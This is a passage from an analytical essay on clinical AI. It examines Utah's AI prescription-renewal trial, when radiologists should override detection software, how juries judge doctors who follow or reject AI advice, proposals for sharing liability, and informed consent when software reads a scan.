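If the program and the doctors had chosen independently, at the same overall rates, their choices would have matched about 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or roughly 0.6. The program is clearly doing more than approving everything, but the 91% figure overstates how closely its choices matched the doctors'.

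The published results also include a figure of 97%, which is biased in the program's favor. It counts every recommendation accepted by either the first physician or a second one, who reviewed only the cases in which the first withheld approval. The second review could therefore only raise the score. If second physicians had also objected to 9% of the recommendations that the first had accepted, both doctors would have endorsed only about 83% of all recommendations.

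The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, makes the better point that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. A program can hardly be expected to agree with doctors more often than that. But the comparison also shows that the doctors are a poor standard. If two doctors disagree on 9% of renewals, and each renewal has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong in each disputed case, so their error rates average at least 4.5%. The average may be higher, because two doctors can also agree on the wrong answer.

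The physicians in this trial could not have caught some mistakes, because they judged only the information that the program had gathered. If a patient did not mention that she was pregnant and the program failed to ask, the doctor would see no reason to refuse the renewal and would approve it. The doctor and the program would agree, even though the renewal could be dangerous. Finding such mistakes would require comparing the renewal with the patient's full medical record or checking on her health some months later.

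### No harm in 250 cases

In a status update about three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself had analysed the cases where its program and a doctor disagreed, and rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the program might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

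The clean record describes the program and a doctor working together, since a doctor had to authorise every prescription. But suppose that all 250 phase-one renewals would have been harmless without the doctor. If the true rate of harm is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

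(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 250 cases without harm put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 3/250, or 1.2%, and 1,000 such cases put it at 0.3%. At a 1.2% rate, 10,000 renewals would injure 120 people. The real rate is probably far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

The office has since tightened the condition for leaving phase one. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is an improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets no longer helps blood thinners to qualify. But if a group includes a rarely taken drug that accounts for only 10 of the 250 prescriptions, a clean record would still be compatible with a rate of harm of about 26% for that drug.

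Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 people, and the danger came from a patient's condition, such as failing kidneys, the bound would be 3/125, or 2.4%.

The rule also depends on someone noticing the harm. Doctronic has to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company that renewed her prescription.

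### The licensing board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the program immediately. Its members, mostly doctors, said they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because patients who keep renewing without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

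The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), named for the state's licensing division and AI office, pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. The response gave a fair reason not to stop phase one, but it did not answer the board's objection to renewals without a clinician's assessment, which applies mainly to the later phases.

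The board's criticism still led to some changes. The office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the headache drug butalbital from the list. It also set up a working group with the board and commissioned an independent review of Doctronic's data. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) recounts that in March, before that review began, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello had criticised the lack of any plan for one.

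In August the trial was still in phase one. Its first year ended in October, and the office had said that continuing it would require a new decision. As of December 2026, it is unclear from the public record whether the office extended the trial or let any group of drugs move to phase two. The state has meanwhile broadened the experiment. In October the company Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out.

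### Why a renewal is easier to hand over

The doctor who prescribed a patient's lisinopril can fully explain why she takes it: she has high blood pressure, and the drug lowers it. The program decides only whether anything has changed that should interrupt the treatment, so less of the decision is unexplained than when software makes a diagnosis or chooses a drug. This advantage shrinks over time, because the doctor's original reasons may no longer apply.

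Passing a case to a doctor also needs little justification, since it usually only delays the renewal. The 31% of escalations that reviewers called overcautious are therefore tolerable errors, though a delay matters more for a patient who has run out of pills. Escalation fails when the program does not notice a problem. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, says the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the phase-one results will be from an older version.

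Harm from some drugs is easier to reverse than harm from others. A patient can stop taking an allergy tablet that makes her drowsy, but nobody can undo a brain haemorrhage caused by a blood thinner. For apixaban and similar drugs, the May memorandum proposes that the program ask about bruising, blood in the urine, planned surgery and the like, and send the case to a doctor if any answer is yes. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. For the most dangerous drugs, the office therefore wants to rely less on the program's unexplained judgement and more on rules that anyone can read and dispute.

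The acne trial lacks the protection of an earlier human prescription, because the software grades the patient's acne from a face scan and picks the treatment. But its scope is much narrower, covering only eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). An opaque decision to prescribe one of these seems easier to defend than an opaque decision to renew a blood thinner, even though a doctor chose the blood thinner.

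### Supporters and critics

State officials and the company make most of the arguments for the trial. Its critics include the licensing board, the American Medical Association, Mello, and Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*.

| | Supporters | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All but five Utah counties are short of primary care doctors, and the program renews a drug in minutes. | An expiring prescription brings patients in for a check-up, which they may now miss. |
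| Clinical judgement | The program asks its safety questions every time, while a busy doctor may approve a queue of refills with little review. | A new headache or rash may come from the drug or from something else, and it takes a clinician to tell. |
| Control | The state receives monthly reports and can cancel the agreement at any time. | Once a product is in use, its maker can change it with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. |

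In its memorandum, the office also compares the program with pharmacists, who in Utah may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval and without seeing the full medical record. It concedes that this is not a complete defence, because a pharmacist may know the customer, and because missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's program mostly deals with. The office decided not to require access to records. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reasons of those who decline.

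Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Side effects and forgetting are among the reasons. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which he says includes being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals could therefore prevent only some of those deaths. About three months into the trial, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

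Whether the risk of a bad renewal is worth taking depends on what would otherwise happen to the patient. The office cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Some of them would run out of medicine without the program, and for them a small risk may be well worth taking. A patient whose own doctor would have checked her kidneys before renewing has more to lose. The published results do not separate these two kinds of patient, and the trial has no comparison group receiving ordinary refills.

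## The radiologist who disagrees with the software

Doctors in the Utah trial can refuse a renewal that the program recommends, and a radiologist can dismiss a program's alarm. Suppose a radiologist and a program both check the same 1,000 brain scans for bleeding. The program judges 900 correctly and the radiologist 850.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 790 | 110 | 900 |
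| Software wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The radiologist and the software give different answers for 170 patients. She makes 100 errors if she always adopts the software's answer and 150 if she never does. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would make only 40 errors, all on scans that both got wrong.

To override the software is to decide against its recommendation. Let p be how often she overrides it on the 60 scans where only she is right, and q how often she overrides it on the 110 where only the software is right. Then

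errors = 100 − 60p + 110q.

Overriding the software some of the time is therefore better than always following it only if p is more than 110/60, or about 1.83, times as large as q. In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

| What she does when they disagree | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 0 | 100 |
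| Never follows it | 60 | 110 | 150 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 55 | 125 |
| Overrides on half of the 60 scans and a fifth of the 110 | 30 | 22 | 92 |
| Always knows who is right | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The software is right in 110 of the 170 disagreements, or about 65%, so her disagreement alone is no reason to prefer her own answer. She needs a sign that turns up more often when the software is wrong than when it is right.

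These sums treat all errors as equally bad, but missing a bleed is usually far worse than raising a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the formula from the case of the premature baby gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. She should then report a bleed whenever she thinks the chance that it is real is above 9%, whether or not the software flagged it.

### Overriding without the software's reasons

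Reasons could help her if they were accurate. In the lung lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists with saliency maps overruled the software more often when it was wrong. But she can also judge an alarm by looking at the scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three programs that look for bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 examinations. The programs marked what they had flagged with an overlay on the images, and human readers could often dismiss the false alarms easily. A radiologist knows what blood looks like on a scan, so an overlay that shows her where to look can help her even though it doesn't explain why the program raised the alarm.

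The same comparison shows why she should look carefully. Adjudicators confirmed 176 bleeds. The programs flagged 24 that the first radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist found 16 of those, so both had missed 8. The true number may be higher, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called normal.

She may also have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's recent brain surgery. If the maker has published the conditions in which the software fails, as London wants, she can check whether any of them applies to this scan.

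Doctors cannot check a program's finding against their own reading when the program detects something people cannot see. A cardiologist usually cannot tell from an ECG that a patient has a low ejection fraction, so she can doubt the program's alarm only because of what she knows about the patient or the program's record. Radiologists are better placed to override a black box because they can often read the image themselves.

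If the software's confidence were well calibrated, a radiologist could rely on it in place of reasons and override the software mainly when its confidence was low. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which researchers at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to a panel of radiologists and 16 general-purpose and medical AI models. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero.

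The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and the best model 758. The strongest models nearly matched the radiologists on raw accuracy but scored fewer points because several gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Some would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. A radiologist who trusted these models when they seemed sure would have followed many of their mistakes. The result does not show how well calibrated the specialised programs hospitals buy to find bleeds are, and each of those needs its own test.

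So a radiologist can sometimes override the software well without knowing its reasons, but a general feeling that it is wrong is a poor guide, because clinicians are bad at spotting inaccurate predictions. A hospital could find out how well its own staff override the software by recording every override and later checking who was right.

### What people and software achieve together

People and software often make different kinds of errors, which is why many researchers hope that the two will do better together than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call this complementarity. A doctor and a program achieve it on a set of cases if

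their errors together < the smaller of (the doctor's errors alone, the software's errors alone).

In the example, the radiologist would have to bring the total below 100, which is also the condition for overriding to be useful.

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. The radiologist in the example is less accurate than her software, so on this evidence she would probably do worse by overriding it than by following it. Many of the experiments had nothing to do with medicine, and all of them predate current software, so they give reason for caution about overriding but don't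 reliably predict how she would do.

Later evidence from brain scans looks more promising. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several centres (ICH stands for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull), the radiologists were the more accurate partner:

| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.91% | 95.91% |
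| Specificity | 99.83% | 87.35% |
| Bleeds missed | 12 | 45 |

The software detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists detected all 45 that the software missed. The study concludes that together they could reach a sensitivity of 99.7% to 100%.

That figure is only a potential result. A hospital could reach it by treating a scan as a bleed whenever either the radiologist or the software flagged one, but it would then take on the software's false alarms, which affected 12.65% of patients without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. To keep the gain without the false alarms, radiologists would have to dismiss them and still recognise the 12 real bleeds.

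The sensitivities imply about 1,100 patients with a bleed. If one patient in ten had a bleed, about 9,900 did not, and the software would have raised about 1,250 false alarms, nearly all of which the radiologists rejected. Only 12 of the alarms they rejected would have been right, or about 1 in 100. This is well below the 9% threshold, so a radiologist who still sees nothing after a careful look has good grounds for dismissing such an alarm. But a radiologist who has just dismissed 99 false alarms may check the next one less carefully.

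In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists who used software found more cancers than those who did not. The trial had no group whose mammograms only the software read, so it cannot show that radiologists and software together do better than either alone.

Ferrario and colleagues point out several limits of complementarity as a goal. It is a relative measure, so a bad doctor and a bad program can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. The condition also ignores the size of the gain and the effort required. In the example, 99 errors would satisfy it as well as 50 would, even if the radiologist had to spend twice as long on every scan. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the effort as well as the gain.

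Their main point is that nobody can tell whether a team has achieved complementarity when the decision is made, because that requires knowing the right answers, and a radiologist who knew them would not need the software. They fit complementarity into computational reliabilism, a view developed by Durán, one of the three. A record of past complementarity is evidence that this doctor and this program, working in this way, form a reliable process, which helps a patient or a regulator decide whether to accept the results.

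This seems right for a hospital deciding how its radiologists should use a program, but it gives the radiologist little help with the scan in front of her. If her record with the software is 92 errors in 1,000, she is doing better than the software alone. However, she can't tell from that record whether today's override will be one of the 30 good ones or the 22 bad ones.

### Blame for overriding, for following, or for neither

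Suppose a radiologist dismisses an alarm and the patient turns out to have a bleed. The case for blaming her is that she overruled a program with a better record than hers and could not say what was wrong with its answer. Chan predicts that people will accuse doctors in this position of professional irresponsibility.

Philosophers call this situation peer disagreement, and Chan draws here on work by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens. When two radiologists disagree, each can ask what the other saw, and one of them may change her mind. A radiologist cannot ask this of a black box, so she has to accept or reject its output without knowing the reasons behind it.

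Chan advises her to ask a human colleague. If the colleague helps her see that the software is right, she has used the software as a "co-pilot", which Chan allows. If she still disagrees, he thinks she may ethically follow her own judgement, because doctors owe patients their own objective professional opinion and patients benefit from a doctor who can explain her decisions.

Part of this advice would lead to more errors. In the example, a radiologist who went by her own judgement in every disagreement would make 150 errors, 50 more than if she had always followed the software. Some of those patients would be badly hurt, and being able to explain the decision to them would be poor compensation. Asking a colleague is better advice, but if the colleague settles every dispute, the results are better than always following the software only if the colleague is right in more than 65% of them. The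 disputed scans are probably the hard ones, and a colleague with the same training may make the same mistake as the radiologist.

One could also blame a radiologist who follows the software. Suppose she sees no bleed, defers to the alarm, and withholds a drug that would have saved the patient from a severe stroke. She had reasons for her own reading and gave it up for an unexplained answer. She could reply that the program is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, and that she looked again and found no sign that this scan was an exception. I think that is a good justifying reason, provided she did look again. Otherwise, she would have had the same reason to follow the software on every scan, and the hospital would have had no use for her opinion.

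On a third view, she is not to blame whichever choice she makes. She did not select the program, cannot examine it, and has minutes to decide. Hendrik Kempt and two colleagues argued in 2022 that a doctor and a program can disagree without either being at fault, and warned that such disagreements may shift the burden of proof onto the doctor. They looked for conditions under which a doctor can disagree meaningfully and keep her moral responsibility.

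Blaming the radiologist for every bad result would be a mistake. In the table's 92-error policy, 22 of her 52 overrides are wrong, yet eight fewer patients in every 1,000 get the wrong answer than if she always followed the software. If she expected blame for each of the 22, she would do best to stop overriding, and her patients would lose that benefit. But she can still be at fault for how she decided, for example if she dismissed an alarm without looking at the part of the scan it marked. The hospital can be at fault too, if it never told her how often the software's alarms are false.

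### How jurors judge a chemotherapy dose

Courts may see it differently. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and injured her by breaking it. US juries often decide whether the doctor broke that duty, by asking what other doctors normally do or what a reasonable doctor would have done. Legal scholars had worried that this would deter doctors from following unusual advice from software, however good it was.

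Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested that worry in March 2020 on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A program called Oncology-AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a high score means a low risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, and analysed the other 1,356. Including everyone gave similar results.

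Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German judges usually rely on independent, court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' views matter more there than the public's. The table gives the average ratings.

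| Software's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings. Their confidence intervals show that it should be 6.07.)

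Every group judged the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose most harshly. When the software recommended the unusual dose, people judged a doctor who refused it and gave the normal one no more favorably than a doctor who accepted it, and in 2020 slightly less favorably. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people weigh both the usual practice and the software's advice, so malpractice law may do more to encourage doctors to follow software than to deter them.

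The American penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by software, or the two samples may have differed. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice as equivalent, but they counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points on this scale, as equivalent. That margin is generous, because it also includes the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice, which they treat as a real effect.

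Because the patient in the story always comes to harm, the software's advice is wrong whenever the doctor accepts it and right whenever she rejects it. Participants judged doctors who rejected good advice more harshly than doctors who accepted bad advice. The patient's lawyer can point to a rejected recommendation as an obvious alternative, while a doctor who followed bad advice can say that the software misled her. However, the participants heard no expert witnesses, and each side would have called some at a trial.

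Insurers are more cautious about unusual advice. Richard Anderson runs The Doctors Company, the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States. He argues that following AI advice that departs from the standard of care can put a doctor at legal risk, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He also says he has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far, so his view, like the ratings, is untested in court.

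### How jurors judge a missed bleed

The radiologist's case is simpler than the chemotherapy story because she has to decide whether something is there. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Brown's Michael Bernstein and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died of lung cancer.

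Bernstein's team assigned each participant at random to one of five conditions. In one, the story did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used AI, which either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. For the brain bleed, the shares who sided with the patient were:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
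| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about a third |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports this figure and adds that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks that people often see AI as magic that gets everything right, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicted it once they know it makes mistakes.

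In court, software that disagreed with a radiologist hurts her more than software that agreed with her helps. Disagreement raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points, while agreement lowered it by about 6. If she misses as many bleeds with the software as without it, her average risk in court goes up once the software catches more than about a quarter of her misses. In the brain-scan study it caught all of them. However, the hospital bought the software in the hope that she would miss fewer bleeds.

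Verdicts like these could also discourage radiologists from overriding the software even when doing so reduces errors. If every error in the 1,000 scans led to a trial and every jury decided as Bernstein's participants did, a radiologist who always followed the software would make 100 errors, all with its agreement, and lose about 50 trials. The radiologist with 92 errors would make 70 with the software's agreement and lose about 35 of those trials. She would make the other 22 against its advice and lose about 16 of those, for a total of about 51. The example is unrealistic because few errors lead to lawsuits and Bernstein's participants judged only missed abnormalities, but it shows how a doctor who carefully overrides the software can lose more trials than one who always follows it.

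Grayson Baird, another member of the Brown team, describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI even when they think it is wrong, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. When they go along with a false alarm, the patient faces extra scans and worry, and healthcare costs rise for everyone. One quick extra scan may be worthwhile to catch a few more bleeds, but risky tests are not if 99 in 100 of the disputed alarms are false.

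The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether radiologists can reduce their legal risk by changing when they look at the AI's result. In a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old man who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged bleeding on his brain scan, but the radiologist saw none, and he was given t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse. He suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the result. In the first version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second.

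The two radiologists made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm, so participants were responding to how the radiologist reached her decision. I think they were right to. A radiologist who reads the scan first forms an opinion the software could not have influenced, then has to consider why the software disagrees. The calculation of whether to override the software also depends on her reading first, because it assumes two independent answers. If she sees the alarm first and follows it, nobody can find out which scans she would have read correctly alone.

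The experiment cannot show whether the second reading or the early first reading made the difference, because it tested them only together. Two readings also take more time, and hospitals often buy software to save time. The experiment also didn't test whether radiologists who read twice make fewer mistakes. If they don't, the extra reading protects the doctor in court without helping her patients.

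### Proposals to share the liability

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators, because they see the doctor as controlling the technology. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

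A company that sells a black box can also use its contract to leave liability for errors with doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, wants to change this. In August 2026 it published a framework for the doctor's role, insisting that doctors remain central to patient care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). In October it added a framework on who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI, which Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes as a more detailed account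 of how to divide that responsibility.

On 9 November its House of Delegates turned to legislation and adopted a policy with these demands:

- The law should not hold doctors liable for deciding against an AI tool or for rejecting its advice.
- When a doctor uses an AI product as intended and a defect in it harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable.
- Hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.
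- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* covers the proposed protection for doctors who decline AI advice, and Bettelheim covers the demands on hospitals and AI companies.

The third demand is the easiest to defend. A hospital that makes every radiologist use a program has made a decision that none of them can undo, and it can test the program first more easily than any of them. The fourth would help radiologists in their daily work, since a doctor who doesn't know how often a program's alarms are false has little idea when to override them. It would also give juries the information that made Bernstein's participants more lenient.

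The first demand worries me, at least if lawmakers wrote it broadly. In Bernstein's brain bleed case, the software found the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the finding. The maker would owe nothing, because its product had worked. If the law also protected the radiologist for declining the advice, the brain-damaged patient would have nobody to sue. Lawmakers could instead write a narrower rule that disagreeing with software is not in itself evidence of negligence. A patient could still win by showing that the radiologist hadn't looked at the marked area, or had missed something that most radiologists would have seen.

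The AMA's positions are also in some tension. It says that doctors must stay in charge of care, but also that they should often not be liable for what happens when they use software. These positions are compatible if a doctor is liable for her own judgement and the company is liable for defects that she could not have found. The AMA gives the example of software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, when the doctor may be unable to check what went into it. But if she could have checked and did not, protecting her from liability would remove one reason to be careful.

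Vendors and hospitals have their own interests in the outcome. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, and say opacity makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA not to impose extra monitoring after launch regardless of how risky a product is. If both got their way, hospitals would leave the monitoring to companies that might do little of it.

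In the United Kingdom, Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists, has called for law reform on similar grounds. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) summarises its paper, which says that a doctor who rejects good AI advice may face a negligence claim, while one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink", the easiest person for an injured patient to sue. That doctor may have little control over the system and only a limited understanding of how it reaches its conclusions.

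Part of the problem is a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless (strict liability). Courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a product for this purpose. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how the law applies to new technology, the Act would cover AI built into a smart fridge but not AI sold on its own. European legislators are amending their product liability law to include AI, and the Law Commission plans to review the law in England and Wales.

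Strict liability would suit black boxes in one way, because a patient would not have to find out what went wrong inside the program or which of several companies was careless. But she would still have to show that the program was defective, and one wrong answer doesn't show that. A program that is right about 900 scans in 1,000 may be performing as its maker promised even when it misses a bleed. To decide how many errors make a program defective, a court would need the kind of evidence that trials and independent tests provide.

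Phillips defends the more flexible law of negligence, under which a court can ask what each party should have done. It could blame a manufacturer for exaggerated claims and a hospital for installing a program without assessing or monitoring it. Doctors may lack the time and knowledge to assess a program, she argues, but someone in the hospital's procurement team surely owes that duty to them and their patients. This flexibility creates uncertainty, because courts have not yet built up a body of decisions on medical AI. Courts do consider professional guidance when deciding what a reasonable doctor would do, so a body such as a royal college of radiologists could reduce the uncertainty by stating what a radiologist should do when she disagrees with an alarm. On the evidence so far, a sensible start would be for her to read the scan before seeing the software's answer and to write down her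 reasons if she rejects it.

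## Consent when a scan is read by software the doctor cannot explain

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treating her. If he recommends treatment based on software's reading of a scan, and he cannot explain that reading, it is unclear whether she knows enough to consent.

### The spinal operation behind the legal test

American law on what doctors must tell patients owes much to *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, had spinal surgery for severe back pain. The surgeon, William Spence, had told Canterbury's mother that it was no more serious than any other operation. A day later Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even without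 a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients about this risk, because some would then refuse surgery they needed.

The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, and the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on appeal. Most American courts at the time asked whether doctors customarily mentioned such a risk. The D.C. Circuit objected that this let doctors decide what patients could know. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant in deciding about the treatment. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. Doctors do not have to list every remote danger, but even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material.

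The court allowed two exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if delay would be more dangerous than treatment. A doctor may also withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment.

A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment. About half of American states still judge disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients.

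### What the doctor can tell her

Suppose a scan shows a small spot on a woman's lung, and her doctor can't tell by looking whether it is cancer. A program puts the probability at 80%, and he recommends surgery to remove part of the lung. If the program is well calibrated, 20 of every 100 patients with this result would have the operation without having cancer.

| What she might ask | What he can answer | Does it bear on her decision? |
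|---|---|---|
| How often is a result like mine wrong? | About one time in five | Yes, it is the chance of needless surgery |
| Did the tests include people like me? | Yes or no, if the maker has published the details | Yes, especially if the program did worse on her group |
| What else could I do? | Have a biopsy, or another scan in a few months | Yes, the court named alternatives explicitly |
| Did software read my scan? | Yes | Disputed |
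| Why does it think my spot is cancer? | Nobody can say | She would like to know, but nobody can tell her |

In Canterbury's case, a 1% risk of paralysis was enough for a jury to consider. Losing part of a lung is less terrible, but a one-in-five chance of losing it unnecessarily would matter to almost anyone. Whatever the law requires about AI, the doctor has to tell the patient the program's error rate because it is a risk of the treatment he proposes.

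Consent does not seem to require an explanation of the program's output. The court asked for risks, alternatives and the likely results of doing nothing, and a patient can weigh these without knowing how the program works. But the doctor should tell her that he cannot check the program's reasoning and that the case for surgery rests mostly on its output, because those facts help her judge how much a biopsy would add.

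Suppose, for simplicity, that a biopsy finds 90% of cancers and never mistakes healthy tissue for cancer. Out of 100 patients like her, 72 would learn for certain that they have cancer. The other 28 would include 8 whose cancer was missed, so each would still have about a 29% chance of having it. A biopsy has risks, such as a collapsed lung, but for many patients the result would be more useful than an account of which pixels raised the score. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can supply much of the explanation that patients' autonomy requires.

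Chan thinks patients need more than this. A doctor may know a treatment's side effects, but if he does not know why the software recommended it or what its predicted chance of success is based on, the patient may struggle to weigh the options against her own priorities. One patient may care most about living longer, and another about avoiding confusion or keeping a sex life.

The doctor can answer most such questions from research on the surgery, without consulting the software. Chan's objection is stronger when the only estimate of success comes from the program, since that estimate may measure something the patient cares little about. Chan also cites research suggesting that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits ignorance and promises to look into a question than in one who dismisses it. Here the doctor could promise a biopsy, but he could not promise to find out how the program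 reached 80%.

### Shared decisions and missing reasons

The law sets a minimum for consent, and many doctors aim higher. Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* argues that black-box AI conflicts with the ideal of patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information, deliberate together and come to see the problem in the same way.

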